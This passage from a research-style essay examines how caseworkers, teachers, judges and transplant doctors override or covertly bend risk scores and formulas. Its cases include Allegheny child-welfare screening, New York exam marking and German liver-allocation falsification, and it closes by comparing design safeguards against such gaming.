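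The screeners could look up the records that the computer had misread, which probably explains much of their success. Their success shows that people can catch a computer's errors when they can check the underlying facts. It is weaker evidence that people can recognise a family for whom a correctly calculated score is misleading, and the case for departing from the score depends on that ability.

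De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that having worked without the tool also helped staff compensate for wrong scores. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this and found no evidence that staff who had been there before the tool compensated better. These staff did follow its scores less closely and send more families for investigation.

### Racial disparity with and without the screeners

Cheng and colleagues compared the screeners' actual decisions with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone and the county had investigated every child with a high score. The gap between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points with the tool alone, compared with 9 points under the screeners' decisions.

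In April 2022 the county told the researchers that it used different data and excluded different cases, and sent them new files. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues reran the figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
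| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The tool alone would have produced a gap more than twice as large as the screeners'. It would also have sent investigators to more children, 58 per cent of the total, but this does not fully explain the difference. If the county had investigated only the children with a mandatory flag, about 26 per cent of the total, the gap would still have been nearly 12 points. The screeners' gap barely changed after the tool came into use, so on these figures they mostly stopped the tool from widening it.

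A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. If more Black children were in danger, for instance because more of their families were poor, equal rates of investigation could leave some of them unprotected. Cheng and colleagues originally found that the tool alone would have been 4.5 points more accurate than the screeners. With the county's new data, it would have been 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which was better, and a result that reverses when the list of cases changes would be hard to trust.

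According to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, the county replied publicly that the tool simply helps social workers do their job and that they can override it. In July 2026, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan called the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical" in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, because the tool was not designed for use without human supervision. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool.

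Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared decisions before and after the county adopted the tool, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Before adoption, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. Stapleton and colleagues counted children rather than reports and covered only 2015 to 2018, which may be why they found so little change.

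Most of the improvement came from high-risk cases, where the tool's default was an investigation. Racial gaps also came to vary less from screener to screener. These results support constraining screeners, while the comparison with the tool alone supports letting them disagree with it. Both conclusions can be right if combining screeners' judgment with the tool led to more equal treatment of families than relying on either alone.

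### Two counties in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether showing staff a score helps children. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties and covered 4,681 children. It randomised by household whether staff could see a score. Teams of about five people heard the report about the family, looked at the score if they had one, and discussed the case until they agreed on what to do. The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated a child's risk of entering foster care, using past records but not the current report. No score, however high, required an investigation.

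Grimon and Mills then checked statewide hospital records. Children whose teams could see the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of 2 per cent. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit also improved by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. They had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the method of combining them.

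The teams did not investigate more families overall, nor more of those with high scores. They seem to have got better at choosing families on other grounds. The children they decided not to investigate had somewhat fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards than the equivalent children in the other group. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children who were investigated, compared with 6 per cent when teams had no score.

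The teams' notes suggest why. Teams that saw a score more often mentioned siblings, custody and what had changed over time. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on how the new report fitted into it. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

The trial compared teams that had a score with teams that didn't, so it does not directly show that departing from a score is better than obeying it. Basing decisions on the score alone was not legally or practically possible, so Grimon and Mills estimated how that would have turned out. They concluded that the teams with a score probably did better than the score alone would have. That estimate depends on more assumptions than the trial's main results.

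Risk scores appear to have had almost no effect on decisions in another Colorado county, Douglas County. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of staff there discussing 207 reports and found only two decisions that changed in response to a high score. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse, but reconsidered some unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a team saw a score of 20 and alerted colleagues who were already dealing with the family. Only some of the 207 reports had a visible score, so two in 207 understates how often a visible score changed a decision.

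Teams accepted scores that matched their own judgment and found fault with those that didn't. One worker dismissed a 19 partly because the boy did get soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces". Another called a 12 "a very neutral number". Some of their criticisms were fair, especially that the score did not account for the current report. But the same was true of the scores they accepted, so a team could use this criticism to dismiss any score it disliked.

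The two counties had similar tools but used them differently, and the researchers looked at different things.

| | Grimon and Mills's county | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|
| When teams saw the score | Before discussing what to do | After reaching a first decision |
| Period studied | A 17-month trial | Soon after the tool arrived |
| What researchers examined | Children's later hospital visits | What teams said and whether they changed their minds |
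| Link between scores and decisions | Almost none | None detected |

The last row suggests that the results conflict less than they seem. In Grimon and Mills's county, a researcher who checked only whether teams investigated high-scoring cases would also have concluded that the tool made little difference. The transcripts cannot show whether Douglas County's children benefited. The transcripts came from a larger randomised trial of the tool, but according to Grimon and Mills, that trial could not reliably detect effects on children either, partly because the pandemic disrupted it.

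The timing of the score may still matter a lot. A team that has already agreed to close a case may treat a high score as an objection to answer rather than a reason to look again, as an undecided team might. Neither study varied whether the score came before or after the decision, so this explanation remains untested.

### Judges who override a bail algorithm

Bail gives a more direct test of overrides, because the algorithm recommends whether to release a defendant and researchers can check how released defendants behave. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) reports that about 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

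The successful judges seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events. Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so the researchers had to estimate part of the comparison.

The bail study's results are much less favorable to discretion than the Colorado trial's, but judges usually decide alone, while the Colorado teams had to convince one another. Grimon and Mills think group discussion and access to information the tool lacked both mattered to their result. The bail study also suggests that a minority of people can improve decisions by overriding a tool, even when overrides do harm on average. A court can identify these people only if it records the algorithm's recommendations.

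### An override leaves the score alone

In all these studies, officials openly departed from the score rather than altering the answers that produced it, a difference that debates about discretion often overlook. If Allegheny's screeners had dealt with wrong scores by altering the information until the scores looked right, De-Arteaga and colleagues would have found them in close agreement with the tool and could not have discovered that the screeners were correcting it.

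An invented example shows what an agency loses when its caseworkers alter answers. When caseworkers fill in the Pruitts' form honestly, 100 families score 4 and another 100 score 5. Within a year, 10 of the families that scored 4 and 20 of those that scored 5 come to harm. Caseworkers are worried about 20 of the families that scored 4, and they are largely right, since eight of those 20 come to harm, compared with two of the other 80. Suppose also that opening a case doesn't affect these outcomes.

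| What the agency's records show | Caseworkers override openly | Caseworkers change a 4 to a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm among families scored 4 | 10 of 100 | 2 of 80 |
| Harm among families scored 5 | 20 of 100 | 28 of 120 |
| Harm among families whose caseworkers disagreed with the form | 8 of 20 | Unknown |

If the caseworkers override the score openly, the agency can see that the form is mediocre and that the caseworkers know something it leaves out. The agency could read those 20 files, perhaps find that many of the mothers had a controlling partner, and add an item about that to the form. If the caseworkers had been wrong, and only two of the 20 families had come to harm, the agency could see that too.

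If caseworkers change the answers instead, the form looks better at predicting harm than it is. Families with a 5 seem about nine times as likely to come to harm as families with a 4, when they are really twice as likely. The agency might reasonably decide that such a good form no longer needs caseworkers, and have a computer answer the questions from records. It would then miss the eight families that the caseworkers had been catching.

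Overrides are hard to evaluate even when they are made openly. Regular visits may prevent harm, so if few of the overridden families came to harm, either the caseworkers overestimated the risk or the visits worked. Stapleton and colleagues point out that this problem affects any prediction that influences the outcome it predicts. But an agency that records its overrides at least knows which families to compare.

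Altered answers can also distort later tools built from them. Suppose caseworkers tick "does not cooperate" whenever they fear for a child for a reason that isn't on the form. A model trained on those forms would associate non-cooperation with danger and give a high risk score to a mother who had only missed some appointments. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* reports that more than 30 US states have adopted WARM, the form whose scores often failed to match caseworkers' notes, and that developers have reused it in more complex systems.

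### Hidden changes to a computed score

A predictive risk model gives staff fewer answers to alter, but they may still be able to alter some. Since 2018 the Allegheny tool has taken some account of the type of allegation, which the screener selects from a list. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors, one of whom mentioned not wanting "to go super crazy on allegations" if that would unfairly raise the score. Staff also ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how the score changed. They described this as a way to learn how the tool worked, but someone who wanted a different score could do the same.

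The county had told its staff little about the model so that they couldn't game it, but this also made it harder for them to know when to disagree with its scores. Some wrongly believed that the type of allegation had no effect on the score, and one supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 for no apparent reason.

Staff who overrode a mandatory flag had to explain why in writing, and an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often this happened. Some staff said they sometimes went along with a score against their own judgement. A supervisor who did this would have sent investigators to a family she thought was safe, and the county would have recorded the case as agreement with the tool.

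### What happens after raters alter the answers

There is much less evidence on outcomes when raters alter the answers. At the European bank, loans that had taken repeated rating attempts defaulted more often, and economists have also followed students whose teachers inflated their exam marks. But the child protection researchers who described altered forms did not compare those children's later outcomes with those of similar children whose caseworkers had scored them honestly. Inflating a CANS score may have helped a foster child in Wisconsin, but staff accounts alone can't establish that. Bosk's interviews also can't show whether Matt's "fixes" spared more families than they endangered.

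The better results for open departures can't fill this gap. A caseworker who overrides the Pruitts' form must give a reason her supervisor will accept, which should discourage some of the worst overrides, but she can tick a different box without anyone's agreement. People also alter answers to raise a payment or lighten a workload, and those changes reflect no extra knowledge about the child.

A child protection agency could examine this much as the bank did. It would need to keep every draft of a form and record what later happened to the child. It would then compare families whose answers changed after an unwelcome result with families who had the same final score on the first attempt.

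## What happened when tools and procedures were redesigned

When an agency changes a scoring tool or who fills it in, comparing scores from before and after provides a rough test of whether raters were bending the tool. If the change blocks the way they were bending it, the distortion should shrink. The comparison is hard to trust when other things change at the same time, as they often do. New York's school exams allow an unusually good comparison because the state changed the marking rules in two steps, and some schools adopted the second change before the others.

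### A second look for near misses

Students at New York's public high schools take standardised tests called Regents exams, scored from 0 to 100. In the early 2000s they needed at least 55 in each of five core subjects for the lowest diploma and 65 for a better one, and the state gradually phased out the lower standard. Teachers marked the exams of students at their own school. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, by Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, covers 1.6 million core exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010.

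State rules required schools to mark a maths or science exam again if it had scored between 60 and 64, just below the pass mark, with different teachers judging the written answers. The aim was accuracy, but re-marking only the near misses could not correct errors in students' favour. A student who got 66 but deserved 64 would keep the pass. The rule also meant that teachers who knew the pass mark re-marked every exam that had fallen a few points short.

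Dee and colleagues estimated how many students would have got each score without manipulation by fitting a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks of 55 and 65. Far fewer exams than estimated fell just below each mark, and the shortfall roughly matched the surplus at or just above it. Teachers had inflated about 44 per cent of the scores that would have fallen just short, or 6 per cent of all core exams.

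Teachers preferred the easy changes. On the English exam, one extra essay point usually raised the final score by four, so a teacher could turn a 61 into a pass by changing one essay mark, but a 60 needed two changes. The pattern of scores suggests that teachers were much less willing to make the second change. They also found multiple-choice answers harder to alter. One chemistry exam in 2001 had no written questions, and the number of scores still jumped at the pass marks, but much less than on similar exams.

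Teachers had little to gain personally. Inflation near the pass marks was more common in 2001 and 2002, before officials began rating schools on exam results, than afterwards. In a randomised experiment, some schools could earn up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included exam passes. Teachers there inflated 41 per cent of near misses, compared with 44 per cent in schools without the bonus. Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers probably wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. They inferred this mainly by ruling out other motives, because their data could not show what teachers were thinking. Teachers were less likely to raise the scores of narrowly failing students who had many absences or a record of bad behaviour, or who were Black or Hispanic.

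### Two reforms, in order

In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the inflated marks. In May the state's Board of Regents told schools to stop re-marking near misses, and from June teachers could mark each written answer only once. In October the board barred teachers from marking their own students' exams, starting in January 2013. New York City prepared by running a trial in which teachers from other schools marked exams at central sites. About half of the city's high schools joined the trial in June 2012.

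| June exams | How schools marked them | Near misses inflated: trial schools | Near misses inflated: other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | At the student's school, with near misses marked again | 73% | 62% |
| 2011 | At the student's school, with no second marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | Centrally in trial schools, as in 2011 elsewhere | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013 | Centrally everywhere | None detected | None detected |

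The table covers only the pass mark of 65, because the mark of 55 no longer mattered to the vast majority of students by 2010. Inflation that year was well above the 44 per cent average for 2004 to 2010.

Inflation fell by about 80 per cent after the board banned re-marking. Newspaper coverage may explain some of that fall, because teachers had just learned that outsiders could see the pile-up. The 2012 comparison is much cleaner because teachers at both groups of schools had read the same headlines and were under the same ban. Inflation disappeared only at the schools where strangers did the marking. The city didn't choose the trial schools at random, though their students' earlier test scores were similar to those at the other schools. We can't tell whether central marking would have worked without the ban, since no school tried it while re-marking was still allowed.

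Central marking suits exams because everything the marker needs is on the paper. If the agency had a stranger score the Pruitts' file, the stranger would have no reason to look for a fifth point. But the caseworker would still have written the file, and she could describe the missed appointment without mentioning that the mother kept the next one.

### What honest marking did to the students

The reforms also allowed Dee and colleagues to estimate how inflated marks affected students. They compared students who scored around the pass mark before and after the change, using higher-scoring students to account for other trends. Having a mark inflated raised a student's chance of graduating within four years by about 17 percentage points. It also lowered the chance of completing the courses for an advanced diploma by about 10 points, though the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing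 to about 20 points.

Their estimates imply roughly the following for 100 students whose marks teachers would have inflated under the old rules, but didn't under the new ones:

- 50 retake the exam, pass within two years and graduate with an ordinary diploma.
- 23 never pass, but would have failed to graduate anyway.
- 17 never pass and miss out on a diploma that an inflated mark would have given them.
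- 10 retake the exam, pass and go on to advanced courses that they would otherwise have skipped.

An undeserved pass therefore helped students who might have dropped out the most, and did some harm to those who would have learned more by studying for a retake. Teachers could not easily have told these groups apart. Across the city, inflation produced about 1,000 extra graduates a year. Whether that was good depends partly on how a diploma's value changes when some people get one without meeting the standard, which the study couldn't measure.

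Honest scoring had a similar drawback in Romania. Dee and colleagues cite research by Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut on cameras officials installed to monitor a high-stakes school exam. Cheating fell, and fewer poor students got into college. An agency that stops its staff from bending a score may need another way to help the people the bending protected. For a student who scored 63, that could mean tutoring and an early retake.

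### Intensive care as a place in the queue

US policy has long aimed to give donor livers to the sickest patients first. Until March 2002, patients in intensive care went ahead of all others, and doctors decided who was in intensive care. *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) repeats newspaper reports that some "intensive care" patients at the University of Illinois were spending weekends at home, and that one was having dinner in a restaurant when he heard that a liver had arrived. Medicare later fined the university $2 million.

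On 1 March 2002 the national transplant network switched to the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease). It uses three blood measurements: bilirubin, creatinine and the INR, which shows how slowly blood clots. Intensive care and time on the waiting list no longer counted. Snyder compared the year before the change with the year after. The share of recipients in intensive care at the time of transplant fell from 24.4 to 13.4 per cent, even though the average recipient was slightly sicker.

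| | Year before MELD | Year after MELD |
|---|---|---|
| In intensive care at transplant, areas with one centre | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| In intensive care at transplant, areas with several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Average MELD score of those patients, areas with one centre | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Average MELD score of those patients, areas with several centres | 26.0 | 31.3 |

Most of the change came in areas where several transplant centres shared the same supply of livers. Before the reform, a centre in one of these areas risked losing livers to a rival if it left its patients on an ordinary ward. After the reform, intensive care patients in these areas were much sicker on average, so the centres had probably been admitting people who didn't need intensive care. Areas with several centres may differ in other ways, and Snyder does not claim to have proved that competition caused the gaming.

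Despite all this, the livers seem to have gone to roughly the right patients. Snyder found no sign that recipients in areas with competing centres became sicker after the reform, compared with recipients elsewhere. They should have become noticeably sicker if those centres had been moving healthier patients ahead of sicker ones until the reform stopped it. If two centres each have one patient who is close to death and one who can wait, and both put their sickest patient in intensive care, those two patients go to the top of the list, where they belonged anyway. The gaming doesn't change who comes first, and the main waste is two unnecessary intensive care beds. But neither centre could safely stop alone, because its dying patient would then fall behind any rival's patient in intensive care.

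### Falsifying the data behind a blood score

Germany had used MELD since 2006, according to *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver Disease (MELD) diagnostics*. Doctors reported the blood test results used in the score to Eurotransplant, the organisation that allocates donor organs in Germany and several other countries. In 2012 it emerged that some doctors had been making them up, even though such results seem easy to verify.

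The easiest method was to report dialysis that had never happened. Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood and would make failing kidneys look healthy, so the rules set creatinine at 4.0 for anyone who has had at least two sessions in the past week. The standard formula is

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43.

Otto (2013), in *Regelverstöße in der Transplantationsmedizin* ("Rule violations in transplant medicine"), gives the example of a patient with a bilirubin of 8.5, an INR of 1.8 and a creatinine of 1.2, which give her a MELD score of 23. If her doctor falsely reports dialysis, her creatinine counts as 4.0 and her score rises to 34. MELD has no cut-off at which a patient qualifies for a liver, so a doctor had no reason to stop at adding a point or two.

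According to Otto, staff could also tamper with the blood itself by adding urine to a sample, sending in another patient's blood, or giving the patient a drug that slows clotting. In other cases, doctors misreported the number and size of tumours, which could earn a patient extra priority under a separate rule. Doctors also listed patients with alcoholic liver disease who had not gone six months without drinking.

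According to Rehsmann's *A revealing scandal* (2023), the investigation began with an anonymous phone call about the university hospital in Göttingen. Auditors then examined all 24 German liver programmes. DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers* reports that they found signs of systematic and deliberate false statements at four of them, in Göttingen, Leipzig, Munich and Münster. According to Otto, 79 of the 105 Göttingen files that auditors checked broke the rules. The four centres accounted for 219 of the 296 files with violations nationwide. In Leipzig, the regional medical association, the Sächsische Landesärztekammer, counted 38 patients whose doctors had reported dialysis that never took place.

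BRF reported that fifteen other centres had smaller violations, but the auditors didn't suspect deliberate falsification there. Five had none. The gaming is therefore unlikely to have cancelled out as it seems to have done in the United States. Patients at honest centres wait longer when only a few centres lie.

### Why the doctors did it, and what changed

Some of the doctors thought the system was giving livers to the wrong people. MELD favours patients closest to death, but some of them are too ill to benefit much from a transplant, while others who could have done well wait until they are just as ill. Zeier (2021), in *The Silence of Organizations*, also blames competition between centres and a hierarchy in which staff followed the head of department rather than the guidelines. A surgeon at one of the four centres told Rehsmann that colleagues judged one another by how many transplants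 they performed.

Healthcare in Europe's *Organ donation* says transplant surgeons' pay had depended on volume, but Zeier writes that investigators usually couldn't show any financial benefit. Both could be true if Göttingen was unusual.

Prosecutors charged the former head of transplant surgery in Göttingen with eleven counts of attempted manslaughter, among other charges. A court acquitted him in 2015, and a federal court upheld the verdict in 2017. Falsifying the data was not a crime at the time, and nobody could establish whether a particular patient had died because another moved up the list.

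The new checks made it harder for one doctor to control the whole process. Treating doctors lost access to the Eurotransplant database, and at most centres a transplant coordinator now enters the data. Critics had doubted that a second signature would be enough. One told the broadcaster DW that two people had evidently been involved in Göttingen already, and suggested adding a specialist from outside transplant medicine. A guideline from December 2012 added an independent doctor to the group that decides on each patient. MHH, the medical school in Hanover, said this met the demand for a "six-eyes", or three-person, check. Involving three people makes corruption harder, but perhaps not when one of them is the other two's boss.

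Auditors can also now inspect a centre without any reason to suspect it. In the first round, which covered transplants of several organs from 2010 to 2012, they checked 4,308 files, according to the *Bericht 2014/2015 der Überwachungskommission gem. § 11 Abs. 3. S. 4 TPG* (2015) from the Bundesärztekammer, Germany's national medical association. There were 13,449 transplants in that period, or roughly three for every file checked. At that rate, if auditors picked files at random, a doctor who falsified one file would have about a 32 per cent chance of having it checked, and a doctor who falsified ten would have about a 98 per cent chance of having at least one checked. The audits continue, and by late 2025 they covered 127 programmes at 46 centres, usually every three years, according to the Bundesärztekammer (2025).

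The amount of falsification these measures prevented is harder to establish. The bodies responsible for the audits have repeatedly judged their own work a success, most recently in the Bundesärztekammer's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2023/2024 der Überwachungskommission und der Prüfungskommission* (2024) and its successor. But Germany introduced the audits, the new data entry rules and the extra doctor at about the same time, during a national scandal, so nobody can separate their effects as Dee and colleagues did in New York. The scandal itself may have led to deaths by reducing organ donation. DRZE reports that 459 people donated organs after death in the first half of 2013, compared with between 548 and 667 in the same months of earlier years.

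### Hiding the formula

Another approach is to hide how the score works, so that raters don't know which answers to change. Colombia tried this after local officials had learned the formula for its first SISBEN poverty score and scores had bunched at the cut-off. When the central government introduced a second version in 2003, it withheld the formula from municipalities, and it kept later formulas confidential too.

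This made it harder for an official to work out which answers would put a family just below a cut-off, but it did much less to stop families from giving false answers themselves. A mother can guess without knowing the weights that a fridge makes her household look less poor, and she can understate everything. By 2016, when the government was planning a fourth version, it was complaining about false answers from households and intended to check them against other official records. The manipulation had apparently shifted from local officials to households, but the complaints are weak evidence of that because they reveal little about how many officials were still helping.

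Secrecy can also protect a bad formula, as it did in Idaho. The state's Medicaid programme pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. An assessor records each person's needs, and a budget tool converts these into a yearly amount. In 2011 many people's budgets fell, some sharply. The state would not explain the calculation because it regarded the formula as a trade secret.

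The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued on behalf of the people affected. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court made the state disclose the formula, which allowed experts to examine it. In 2016 the court ruled that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional right to due process. Among other problems, the state had built it from badly flawed data. A participant who knew only that her budget had fallen could not have discovered this, or even known whether the assessor had made a mistake about her or the formula was wrong.

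An agency can partly reconcile the two aims by hiding different things from different people. The rater might enter the answers without seeing the weights or the running total. Once the decision is final, the person it affects would get the answers, the points for each and a chance to dispute them. This won't keep the weights secret for long, because people will compare their letters and lawyers will share them. But it would still stop the rater from trying different answers until they got the total they wanted.

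New York's experience suggests that agencies may not need much secrecy if they can arrange independent scoring. Everybody knew the pass mark was 65, including the teachers at the central sites, but score inflation still disappeared.

### A limited supply of overrides

Some officials will still disagree with a score that was filled in honestly, and an override lets them say so openly. But if overrides are unlimited, the tool may not constrain anyone. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out how an official should use a fixed number of overrides.

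In their model, a caseworker makes T decisions and can override the default in at most K of them. In each decision, two households need the same place. The default gives it to the household that is worse off, but sometimes the other would benefit more. The gain from overriding is the difference in benefit. She must decide each case as it comes, without knowing what later cases will be like.

An override that she uses today is one that she can't use later. Let V(t, k) be the total benefit she can expect with t decisions and k overrides left. If she has t decisions left, including this one, she should override only when the gain is at least

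V(t − 1, k) − V(t − 1, k − 1).

This is the value of having one more override left for the remaining decisions. It falls to zero by the last decision, when she should use any leftover override for even a small gain.

In an invented example, a caseworker in each of two towns makes two decisions and can override the default once. The default is right half the time. When it is wrong, overriding it always gains 4 in the first town. In the second town, it gains 1 in nine cases out of ten and 31 in the tenth, which also averages 4. In both towns, an override saved for the last decision is worth 2 on average, because half the time the default will be right and there will be nothing to gain. The caseworker in the first town should override at the first opportunity, since 4 is more than 2. The caseworker in the second town should override the first decision only if the gain is 31. She will therefore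 override it only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in the first town.

How often the ideal caseworker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not on their size. Multiplying all these gains by 100 would not change how often she overrides, because the value of waiting would grow by the same factor. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad class of distributions. She should be patient where rare cases matter enormously, and override more routinely where most cases offer similar gains.

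The researchers compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which offers more support and is scarcer. The caseworkers had no scoring tool at the time, so the researchers trained a simple decision tree to predict the usual placement from 34 facts about a household, and counted any placement that differed from the prediction as an override.

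These overrides varied with the supply of places. When more people than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers were less likely to put a household in a shelter if the tree predicted transitional housing. An increase of one standard deviation, or about four exits, lowered the odds by 19 per cent. Overrides were also more common on Mondays and in October, when the federal financial year begins. That could mean that caseworkers use their discretion early in the week and the financial year, but Pokharel and colleagues point out that a backlog of difficult weekend cases could also produce the Monday peak.

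The data fit the idea that caseworkers ration their discretion, but they don't test a quota, because nobody in St. Louis had a fixed number of overrides. The study also did not examine whether the departures helped the households. A real quota would let an agency learn a lot from the cases in which staff chose to use one of their few overrides. But staff could get around it through their answers on the form. If the Pruitts' caseworker had used up her overrides by March, she could still tick "does not cooperate".

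### Comparing the design choices

Each change to a tool blocks only some ways of bending it, and the evidence is much stronger for some changes than for others. The evidence for two more ideas, defining vague items before meeting the family and giving less weight to items that raters can easily alter, comes mainly from experiments and models done outside public agencies.

| Design choice | Bending it blocks | Best evidence | Cost or new gaming |
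|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable items | Stretching vague answers | Snyder found far fewer intensive care patients among liver recipients after the switch to blood tests. In India, fewer eligible people missed out on pensions where criteria became easier to check. | The form may leave out what matters most. Raters may falsify the underlying record, as German doctors did. |
| Independent scoring | Lifting the score of someone the rater knows or wants to help | Dee and colleagues found that central marking cut inflation from 17 per cent of near misses to almost none. | It takes staff time, and whoever gathers the evidence can still slant it. |
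| Logged re-runs | Trying answers until the result changes | A European bank's hidden log exposed loan officers who re-entered details. Loans that passed narrowly after repeated attempts defaulted more often. | Honest corrections look suspicious. Raters who know the weights can work out the answers on paper first. |
| Audits by re-scoring | False entries and one-sided readings of the evidence | German auditors found violations in 79 of the 105 Göttingen files they checked, in Otto's figures. The evidence that audits deter bending is weaker. | Audits are expensive, and raters may write notes that justify a false answer. |
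| Graded consequences instead of a cut-off | Small lifts over a line | Support comes mainly from formal models, in which the pile-up disappears. | Every extra point now brings a gain, so raters may inflate scores across the whole range. |
| Withheld weights | Aiming for a cut-off | In Colombia, the pile-up appeared after local officials had received the formula. | People can't challenge mistakes, as in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Raters can discover the weights by re-running the form. |
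| Open override with reasons | Changing answers to express disagreement | Allegheny County's records showed that screeners had caught some wrong scores. Polish counsellors rarely used their override and worked around the tool instead. | If explaining an override takes more effort than changing an answer, raters will change the answer. |
| Separating assessment from payment | Inflating scores for money | Indian loan officers rated the same loans as safer when their pay depended on volume. Wisconsin staff took 7ei, which didn't affect payments, more seriously than CANS. | The agency needs another way to set payments. Raters may still bend scores out of sympathy, as New York's teachers probably did. |
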